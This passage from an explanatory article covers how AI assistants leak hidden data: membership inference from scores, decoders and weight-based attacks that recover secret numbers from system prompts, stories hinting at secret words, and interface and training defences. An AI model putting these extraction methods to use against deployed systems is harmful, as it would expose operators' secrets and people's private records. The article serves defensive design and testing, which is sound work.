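Aerni and colleagues reached a similar result with HAMP, a later defence that combines special training with masked scores. With the masking on, the likelihood-ratio attack found only 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For deliberately mislabelled records, a label-only attack raised the share found by more than ten percentage points, but still found fewer than half as many as an attack on the unmasked scores.

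It is less clear that text alone reveals a language model's pretraining data. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that attacks based on changing a few words did no better than chance on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Their own attack, PETAL, has the model continue a text one token at a time and estimates the hidden probabilities from how close in meaning each of its tokens is to the real one. PETAL reached an AUC of 0.64, while attacks that used the real probabilities reached 0.50 to 0.66.

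That comparison shows that text can replace much of the information in the probabilities. It doesn't show that the text or the probabilities reveal membership, because the test set was WikiMIA, where a classifier can separate members from non-members by counting words.

### Asking the model how sure it is

If an assistant shows no score, Ana can ask it for one. Models usually answer with one of a few round numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B, a public model, classified texts from four datasets and stated its confidence each time. The model gave only 8 different values on one dataset, 11 on two others and 12 on the last.

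A scale from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits per answer. With 8 to 12 values, the limit is 3.0 to 3.6 bits. On the dataset with 8 values, more than half of the answers were exactly 95%, so the entropy of one answer was below 2.4 bits, which also limits how much it could leak. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports 15 to 28 different values for six other models, for a limit of 3.9 to 4.8 bits. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a score of 100 in 68.4% of cases.

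So stated confidence works like a heavily rounded score. Users can recover some of the lost detail by asking several times and averaging the answers, if the answers vary. They can recover much more if the interface returns logprobs. Merdjanovska and colleagues took the probability-weighted average of all the digits the model might have written and got between 630 and 2,227 different values per dataset, which is at most 9.3 to 11.1 bits.

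These limits don't show how much a model's stated confidence depends on hidden data. Stated confidence is at least related to the model's hidden scores, and researchers have used it in place of such scores to attack systems that return only text.

### The number that never appears

A language model's ordinary answers may also depend on a secret that it refuses to reveal. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random number in the system prompt and told the models never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it.

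Fairoze and colleagues then gave the models harmless tasks, such as writing a list of random numbers. An attacker can run the same model with secrets they choose, so the researchers collected replies for 1,000 known secrets of each length. They trained a small language model, the *decoder*, to predict the secret from the replies, and tested it on secrets held back from training.

| Digits in the secret | Best results | Guessing |
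|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of secrets from six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 | 100% of secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 | 82% of secrets from Opus, 44% from Gemini | 0.01% |
| 8 | 41% of individual digits from Gemini | 10% |

Each figure is the best from many combinations of task and decoder, so a typical attack would do worse. In the two-digit test, every test value also appeared in training, so the decoder could have learned what each one looked like. A real attacker could do the same, since there are only 100 possibilities. The 82% result is more impressive because the decoder had to recover numbers that were not in its training data. That attack took 200,000 replies to prepare, and each new request depended on the digits recovered so far.

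Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the models leak because they avoid the number they have to protect. They measure this with

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret) / (rate expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret as often as chance would predict.

Suppose the secret is 47, and a model writes random two-digit numbers from 00 to 99 but never 47. A list of 20 reveals little, because at least 80 numbers are missing. After 100 numbers, about 36 others are missing on average. After 500, that average is below one, so 47 stands out.

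No single list shows that the model is withholding anything, but the absence of 47 across many lists reveals the secret, as a refusal can, because the model's output depends on what it is protecting. To reveal nothing, the model would have to write 47 as often as it would if 47 were not the secret.

### How well avoidance explains the leak

In some tests, Fairoze and colleagues added other numbers of the same length to the prompt. The decoder still recovered the protected number from four models but did no better than chance on the other numbers, as expected if the models avoided only the protected one. Across the eight models, stronger suppression went with more leakage (rank correlation 0.95), but most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leak a lot and models that leak little. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, avoided the secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 (0.63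 against 0.69) but leaked more.

The wording of the secrecy instruction made a large difference for some models. For Opus, the decoder got 64% of the digits of two-digit secrets right when the instruction was a long, formal policy, but only 5% when it was a one-line instruction, below the 10% expected from guessing. The decoder had trained only on a third wording, so one trained on the one-line instruction might have done better. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wording hardly mattered.

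Avoidance may be only part of the explanation. Fairoze and colleagues also tested versions of a public model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, from different stages of its training. An attacker trying to learn a two-digit secret starts with 6.6 bits of uncertainty. Replies from the final version reduced this to 1.4 bits, but replies from the earliest version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, already reduced it to 2.9 bits.

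The secret also affected text without numbers. In a test with 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret, the researchers removed every digit from the replies and still recovered the secret 61% of the time for Opus, compared with 10% by guessing. The test had only 80 cases per model, but a model avoiding the secret digit can't directly explain the result, because the remaining text had no digits.

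Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing detectable when the secret had four or more digits. The attacks work only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the prompt singles out the secret as something to protect. Two-digit secrets leaked mainly through tasks that produce many numbers, with no measurable leak through open-ended writing or conversation. The main results date from April 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

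### Working backwards with the model's weights

An attacker who has the model's weights needs far fewer replies. This is realistic if the operator uses a public model. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, gave the public model Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it not to reveal the PIN and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. Their attack tries different PINs in a private copy of the system prompt and calculates how probable each observed list would be. For n lists, the score of a candidate PIN s is

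score(s) = Σ (average log-probability of the tokens in list i, given s)

where the sum runs over all n lists. The PIN with the highest score is the attacker's best guess. The attacker calculates the log-probabilities privately, so the operator's interface doesn't have to return any, unlike in most of the earlier attacks on hidden prompts.

To rule out simple copying, Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 of the remaining lists, the attack identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly and placed 36 of the 50 among its top five guesses. Each PIN had 10,000 possible values.

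One list usually isn't enough, but small differences add up over many lists. If each list were twice as probable with the right PIN as with a particular wrong one, 20 lists together would be about a million times as probable. An operator who used the same filter in a product could even make matters worse, because users would never see the PIN in a list and could look for the missing number, as in the example of 47.

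The attack was much weaker on two other public models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Its success also depends on how much the replies vary. In an easier test, the attacker saw a single list and had to identify which of four PINs was in the prompt, or that none was. The attacker was right 77% of the time when the model did the usual task. When the model had to choose numbers from 1 to 10, it wrote nearly the same list every time, and the attacker's accuracy fell to 20%, the same as guessing.

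Stricter instructions reduced this leak, but a more forceful policy increased it for Opus. Accuracy in the easier test fell from 79% to 60% when the prompt included an instruction not to let the PIN affect the model's numbers, and to 44% when it included a warning about a check for leaks. The two studies used different models, attacks and wordings, so they don't show which kind of instruction is safest. No instruction in either study stopped the leak in every model.

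### Stories about a secret word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but one model whose word was "violin" described a wooden stringed instrument and its bow.

The same model then read two stories and chose which one went with a given word. The best result was 79% correct, compared with 50% by chance. In 14 of 30 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, the reader could name the secret word within 20 guesses.

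Holtzman and West also told the models to avoid any theme connected with the word. For six of the seven models, the reader's accuracy fell well below 50%, because the stories strayed so far from the secret that the other story looked like the better match. With GPT-5.4, the reader was right only 8.8% of the time, so an attacker who knew this could reverse every choice and be right 91.2% of the time. If both stories are equally likely beforehand, each choice gives about 0.57 bits of information, compared with only 0.02 bits under the milder instruction, where the reader was right 41.9% of the time.

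Across all seven models, the stricter instruction reduced the number of trials in which readers named the word from 45 to 2 out of 210. It therefore hinders an attacker who has no idea what the secret is, but can help one choosing between two possibilities. The second attacker would first have to find out that the choices need reversing, for example by testing the model with known words.

Short jokes leaked nothing, apparently because the models kept telling the same ones for different secret words. Opus told an identical joke for 11 of the 15 words. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no detectable leak in their stories, while a version with 70 billion reached 84%.

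The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because each model's 420 comparisons reused stories about the same 15 words and so were not independent. With 15 randomly chosen nouns instead, accuracy for the four leakiest models fell to between 60% and 70%.

All of these attacks need the secret to be in the model's input, and most of the test prompts contained little else. The clinic's prompt would also contain house rules and patient files, which might weaken the influence of any one fact. Fairoze and colleagues tested something similar by moving a two-digit secret from an explicit instruction into a file of personal notes that also contained a biography and six other numbers. The share of secrets they recovered fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4, but stayed high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 54% before the move and 60% after.

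## How interface design changes the amount leaked

Moving a two-digit secret into a file of notes sharply reduced how much two of three models leaked, with no change to the models. Operators make similar choices when they decide which numbers appear on the screen, how to word a refusal, which files the model receives and how many questions one person may ask. Each choice can reduce the number of possible outputs, make the outputs depend less on the secret, or both.

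Most operators build on another company's model, so their options start with what that company's interface returns.

### What the main interfaces return in late 2026

The providers' documentation describes what a developer receives. The clinic's developer could pass all of it on to Ana, or only part.

| Models | Log-probabilities | How a blocked output appears |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available | A separate refusal item with an explanation |
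| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | The same |
| Gemini | Documented for up to 20 candidates per token, but withdrawn for 3.X models | A code for the reason |
| Claude | No such field in the documented response | The code "refusal", with a policy category |

According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for logprobs unless they set reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. The guide gives no reason for the restriction.

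OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its main interface, lists the logprob as a "number" without limiting its digits. Developers can also request the search results behind an answer, including file names, the retrieved text and a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each result. That score also depends on the hidden documents, so a developer who displays it gives users another number to compare.

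Providers can change what an interface returns without notice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for up to five candidates per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only one, and requests for more failed. A later poster reported that GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20. An operator who relies on a provider's restriction should therefore keep testing it.

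Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes logprobs as floating-point numbers and again gives no limit on digits. It covers Gemini 4 but doesn't list which models return logprobs. The clearest statement about the previous generation is in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. J_Kvt asked whether the missing logprobs were a bug, and the reply was that 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

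Developer interfaces reveal more about refusals than a chat window does. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three kinds. If a safety classifier stops the output, the developer receives the code "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber" and an explanation. If the input fails a validation check, the developer receives an error, and if the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text. Developers can therefore tell a classifier's refusal from the model's own. Some text may already have reached the user when the classifier stops the output, in which case the user can also see where it stopped.

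Google has separate codes for responses blocked for safety, recitation, blocked terms, prohibited content and sensitive personal information, and rates the likely harm in four bands from "negligible" to "high". Most of these signals reveal nothing hidden if they depend only on the user's request. The code for personal information is riskier when the model's input includes patient files. If a question about a stranger gets an answer but the same question about Daniel Weller triggers that code, the model's draft answer probably contained personal data about him. The developer can prevent this leak by replacing every code with one message, as long as the question about a stranger gets that message too.

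Hiding internal signals from the normal display may not keep them secret. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), a report for the security firm Quarkslab, describes a support assistant that exposed its internal safety classifier's output.

### Fewer outputs or less dependence

The table compares the main design choices. "Fewer outputs" means a lower limit on how much information the replies can carry, and "less dependence" means the secret has less influence on which reply appears.

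| Design choice | Fewer outputs | Less dependence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the score | Yes | No | Users can't see which answers are weak |
| Show bands instead of decimals | Yes | No | Users can't apply their own thresholds |
| Return fewer candidates | Yes | No | Developers can't see the alternatives |
| Add noise | No | Yes | Less accurate scores |
| Use one message for "forbidden" and "absent" | Yes | Yes | Honest users may misread it |
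| Keep each user's filter separate | No | Yes, on other users' queries | Attackers can use many accounts |
| Limit queries | Yes, in total | No | Heavy users run out |
| Train for lower confidence | No | Yes, on training records | Retraining, and less useful scores |
| Train with differential privacy | No | Yes, with a guarantee | Less accurate answers |
| Keep the secret out of the model's input | No | Yes, entirely | The assistant can't use it |

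Returning fewer candidates can greatly reduce the maximum amount of information a response can carry. If each of Google's logprobs is a 32-bit number, 20 candidates can carry up to 640 bits for every token of the answer, before counting which tokens they are. The single two-decimal logprob described earlier carries at most 10 bits. But the rounding experiments showed that even coarsely rounded scores can easily reveal one bit about a training record, and if the interface returns no score, an attacker can use the stability of the answer instead.

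Query limits work best against attacks that need many replies. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, another thread on Google's forum, a developer reached the daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. Recovering a private key from a memorisation filter took about 340,000 queries, which one account limited to 100 a day would need more than nine years to send. Testing whether a retrieval store holds a particular document took only five questions, so a limit of 100 a day would hardly affect it.

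A uniform refusal has to look the same in every way that a user can observe. The wording "I found nothing that you have access to" helps little if forbidden files produce a different status code or a slower reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends sending refused requests to another Claude model, which often answers them. Users then see fewer refusals, but a delay or a change of style could reveal that the first model's output triggered the filter. The same signs could reveal a triggered filter when a system regenerates a reply from a dummy prompt.

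Giving each user a separate filter completely removes the leak between users. If the clinic compared each skin photograph only with earlier ones from the same account, a relative could no longer find out whether anyone else had submitted Weller's. However, detection would be weaker, because someone with 50 accounts could submit 1,000 slightly altered images while each account's log held only 20.

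### Why fresh noise averages out

Suppose Ana knows that the assistant's score would be 71.2% if Weller's file mentions diabetes and 88.6% if it doesn't, and she starts out thinking the two are equally likely. To hide the difference, the system adds a new random amount to every score, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ana repeats her question, averages the scores and chooses whichever of the two values is closer to the average.

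Some of the random amounts are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. After n readings, the standard deviation of the average is

10 / √n

while the gap between the two true scores stays at 17.4 points.

| Readings | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that Ana is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 81% |
| 4 | 5 points | 96% |
| 9 | 3.3 points | 99.5% |

The operator would have to triple the noise to limit Ana to 81% after nine questions, which would make each score nearly useless to everyone else.

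One remedy is to add the same noise every time a question is repeated, which the system can do by calculating the noise from the question and a secret key. Ana's nine readings would then be identical, but she could still get new noise by changing the question slightly, as with Facebook's audience sizes. Using one fixed amount of noise for every question about Weller would let Ana cancel it by subtracting one of his scores from another.

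The other remedy is a budget. Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *One Parameter Defense*, use a definition under which the whole exchange between a user and the system, including every question and reply, must satisfy differential privacy. If the total ε is 1 and the system allows 100 questions, the simplest division gives each question an ε of 0.01. The standard Laplace method then adds noise of scale

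Δ / ε

where Δ, the *sensitivity*, is the most that one record can change the score. Weller's file might in principle move a score anywhere between 0 and 1, so Δ is 1 and the scale of the noise is 100, on a number that can't exceed 1. The display would be useless.

Budgeted noise is more practical when one record has little influence on the score, as may be true of one patient among thousands in a training set. With a Δ of 0.0001, the noise scale would be 0.01, or one percentage point. Proving such a small Δ for a neural network is difficult. The system must also stop showing scores once the budget runs out, and it should stop after a fixed number of questions so that the timing reveals nothing.

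Ye and colleagues alter the scores but preserve the order of the classes, so the top answer and the classifier's accuracy stay the same. But if one record can change which class comes first, releasing the order does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, for the same reason that a fixed refusal rule does not.

### Training for less revealing scores

Instead of disguising a score afterwards, developers can train a classifier to be less confident about its training records. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, introduced HAMP, the defence that Aerni and colleagues later tested. It has three parts:

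1. Training normally aims for 100% on the correct class. HAMP sets a lower target, for example 60% for the correct class and 40% for the other when there are two.
2. Training also penalises predictions with low entropy, which put nearly all the probability on one class.
3. When a user sends a query, the system runs a random input as well and shows that input's scores, arranged in the order of the true ones. If the true scores are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 and the random input gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the user sees 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

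The table shows the results for a model trained on 20,000 shopping records. "Members found" is the best attack's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | Accuracy on new records | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 14.4% |
| Replacing the scores only | 80.9% | 8.5% |
| HAMP's two training steps only | 81.2% | 1.9% |
| Full HAMP | 81.2% | 0.4% |
| Differentially private training, ε = 62.5 | about 67% | 0.5% |

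Changing how the model was trained reduced leakage far more than changing what it displayed, which is consistent with evidence that a model's answer leaks information even without a confidence score. Across five datasets, full HAMP reduced the average share of training-set members found from 13.5% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Differentially private training limits how far any one record can move the weights in each step, then adds noise to the step. With an ε of 4, the attacks found only 0.36% of members on average, but the three models that Chen and Pattabiraman trained this way lost about 24 percentage points of accuracy. The privacy guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Ignoring δ, an ε of 4 means that no attack can find more than 5.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The ε of 62.5 in the table gives no useful guarantee,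 since it allows one record to change a probability by a factor of more than 10²⁷.

HAMP has no such guarantee, and Aerni and colleagues' attack on mislabelled records showed that its average result understates the risk to the most exposed people. HAMP's scores also give users little information. On the shopping data, their average entropy after training was about 4.49, where 100 equal scores would give 4.61, so the classes looked almost equally likely. HAMP then replaces those scores with the scores from a random input, so users can rely only on the order of the classes.

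In *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020) trained a second network on records that the classifier had never seen, then used it to make every set of scores more like those typical of such records. This distorted the scores by less than 5.5% and lowered the accuracy of membership inference by up to 15%. The same change also hindered model inversion, making reconstructed inputs up to four times less accurate.

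### Three designs for the clinic

None of these training methods protects Weller's current file, which the model reads after training. The clinic's manager has three designs to compare.

In the first design, which is the current one, the assistant reads patient files, shows confidence to one decimal place and has two kinds of refusal, "I can't discuss that" and "No such patient". Besides its answer text, it can return any of 1,001 scores or either refusal, for a total of 1,003 possible outputs. In the second design, the assistant still reads the files, but it shows confidence only as "low", "medium" or "high" and has one refusal, which leaves four possible outputs.

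The third design again reports scores to one decimal place but keeps all patient files out of the system that answers the public. It also declines questions about a named person's records before looking anything up. It can return any of 1,001 scores or a single refusal.

By the log₂ N rule from earlier, these counts give the following ceilings.

| Design | Outputs | Most bits per question | Most bits in 100 questions | Most bits about patient files in 100 questions |
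|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Files, one decimal | 1,003 | 9.97 | 997 | 997 |
| 2. Files, three bands | 4 | 2.00 | 200 | 200 |
| 3. No files, one decimal | 1,002 | 9.97 | 997 | 0 |

The second design cuts the ceiling by four-fifths, to 200 bits, but revealing whether Weller has diabetes takes only one. If "high" starts at 80%, Ana sees "medium" for Weller's 71.2% and "high" for the stranger's 88.6%, so the bands don't hide the difference. If it starts at 90%, both scores appear as "medium" and she can't tell them apart, though another question might produce scores on either side of a boundary.

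The third design shows as many digits as the first and reveals nothing about the files, because its outputs don't depend on them. Ana might still get different scores for two names, but the difference would be the same whatever Weller's file contained. The table leaves out the answer text, which could carry much more information, up to almost 1,500 bits for a reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The files can influence that text in the first two designs but not in the third.

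The third design can still leak training records, because the clinic trained the model on past consultations. To prevent that, the clinic would have to train with differential privacy or leave the consultations out. The assistant also can't suggest a leaflet based on a patient's history. Staff who need such suggestions could use a separate assistant that searches only the files they may read.

### The case for showing scores

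Removing every score would protect hidden data less than it seems to and take something useful from honest users. Google Cloud recommends logprobs for identifying when a model is uncertain. When Google introduced them for Gemini in July 2025, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, called them more than a debugging tool because developers could see how probable the alternatives to each word were. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using logprobs as a simple confidence signal for classification labels. Products come to rely on such signals, and in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer reports that requests that had worked the day before failed.

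A provider that withholds logprobs from everyone also hinders the auditors and researchers who look for leaks on its behalf. Many of the leakage experiments described above would have been impossible without logprobs, and some defences, including PromptKeeper, need them too. Customers can also use them to detect that a provider has replaced a model without telling them.

Bands seem a reasonable compromise, but their usefulness to users depends on where the boundaries lie. Suppose the clinic's scores are well calibrated and a patient can either follow the recommended leaflet or phone a nurse. The call takes 10 minutes, and following a wrong leaflet wastes 100. The patient should phone when the score is below 90%, because the chance of a wrong leaflet is then above 10%. If "high" starts at 80%, the patient can't tell a score of 82% from one of 99%. Following a leaflet with a score of 82% wastes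 18 minutes on average, 8 more than the call takes. If "high" starts at 90%, the patient can make the right choice without seeing the exact score.

Another patient might lose 1,000 minutes to a wrong leaflet and would need the boundary at 99%, so no short list of bands suits everyone. Bands and exact decimals both mislead users if the model is overconfident. The operator could check past answers and publish how often those marked "high" were right, which would help users without revealing more about any one answer.

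This arithmetic assumes that people weigh consequences and probabilities carefully. None of the studies described here measured whether people decide better or worse when they see "high" instead of "93%", so the actual loss from using bands remains uncertain.

An operator can show different users different levels of detail. The clinic could show bands to visitors, and exact scores to staff and to auditors who work with invented patient files. This relies on the access controls, since anyone who obtains a staff account can see the exact scores.

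### Testing for leaks

The most direct test is to run two copies of the system that differ only in the secret. The clinic could keep Weller's file in one copy, remove it from the other, and send both the same questions. A tester then compares everything a user could observe, including text, scores, codes and response times.

The tester's choice of what to change determines which leak the test can find. Removing the file tests whether the output reveals that the file exists, while replacing "diabetes" with "asthma" tests whether it reveals what the file says. The replacement also keeps the file about the same length, so length alone can't explain a difference in output. The tester also has to compare repeated runs of each version, because a busy service can return slightly different logprobs for identical requests.

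If the replies vary at random, the tester can train a classifier on some of them to tell the two copies apart, then test it on the rest. With equal numbers from each copy, accuracy reliably above 50% proves a leak, though a better classifier might find a larger one.

Finding no difference proves much less than finding one. After 300 requests without a refusal, a true refusal rate of 1% is still plausible. The 1% figure applies only to the kind of question tested, and an attacker may ask a different kind.

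Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited test can miss. They trained two public models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse requests for them. For each of 48 combinations of a secret and a model version, they ran all 4,096 prompts that can be built from four parts with eight options each. In 30 of the 48, at least one prompt made the model print the secret.

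Because they knew every outcome, they could calculate how a smaller test would have done. For a combination in which w of the N prompts leak, a random sample of B prompts misses all of them with probability

C(N − w, B) / C(N, B)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 256 of the 4,096 prompts, a sample misses a single leaking prompt 93.75% of the time, and misses all of seven about 64% of the time. Leaks this rare were common, since 13 of the 30 combinations had seven leaking prompts or fewer. On average, testing 256 prompts would have wrongly cleared 41% of the combinations that leaked. Finding a single leaking prompt with 95% probability would take 3,892 prompts, almost the whole set.

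Even passing all 4,096 prompts did not guarantee that a secret would stay hidden. One combination passed when the model processed the prompts one at a time, but printed its secret when the model processed them in groups of eight. A separate search with other prompts also extracted that secret.

Feng and Stiller prove that this difficulty is general. Anyone can confirm a leak by running the prompt that causes it, but certifying that no permitted prompt leaks is co-NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Certification can be easier for systems with a suitable structure. For instance, a trusted output filter can guarantee that replies never contain the secret by replacing any that do with a fixed harmless one.

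That guarantee covers only the text, because Feng and Stiller count a leak only if the secret, or a simple encoding of it, appears in the output. A system could pass all their tests and still show a different score when the secret changes. Users might also recognise the filter's fixed reply and learn from when it appears. In the clinic's third design, the operator can rule out leaks from the patient files without trying any prompts, by checking that no file, and nothing derived from one, reaches the model or the software around it.
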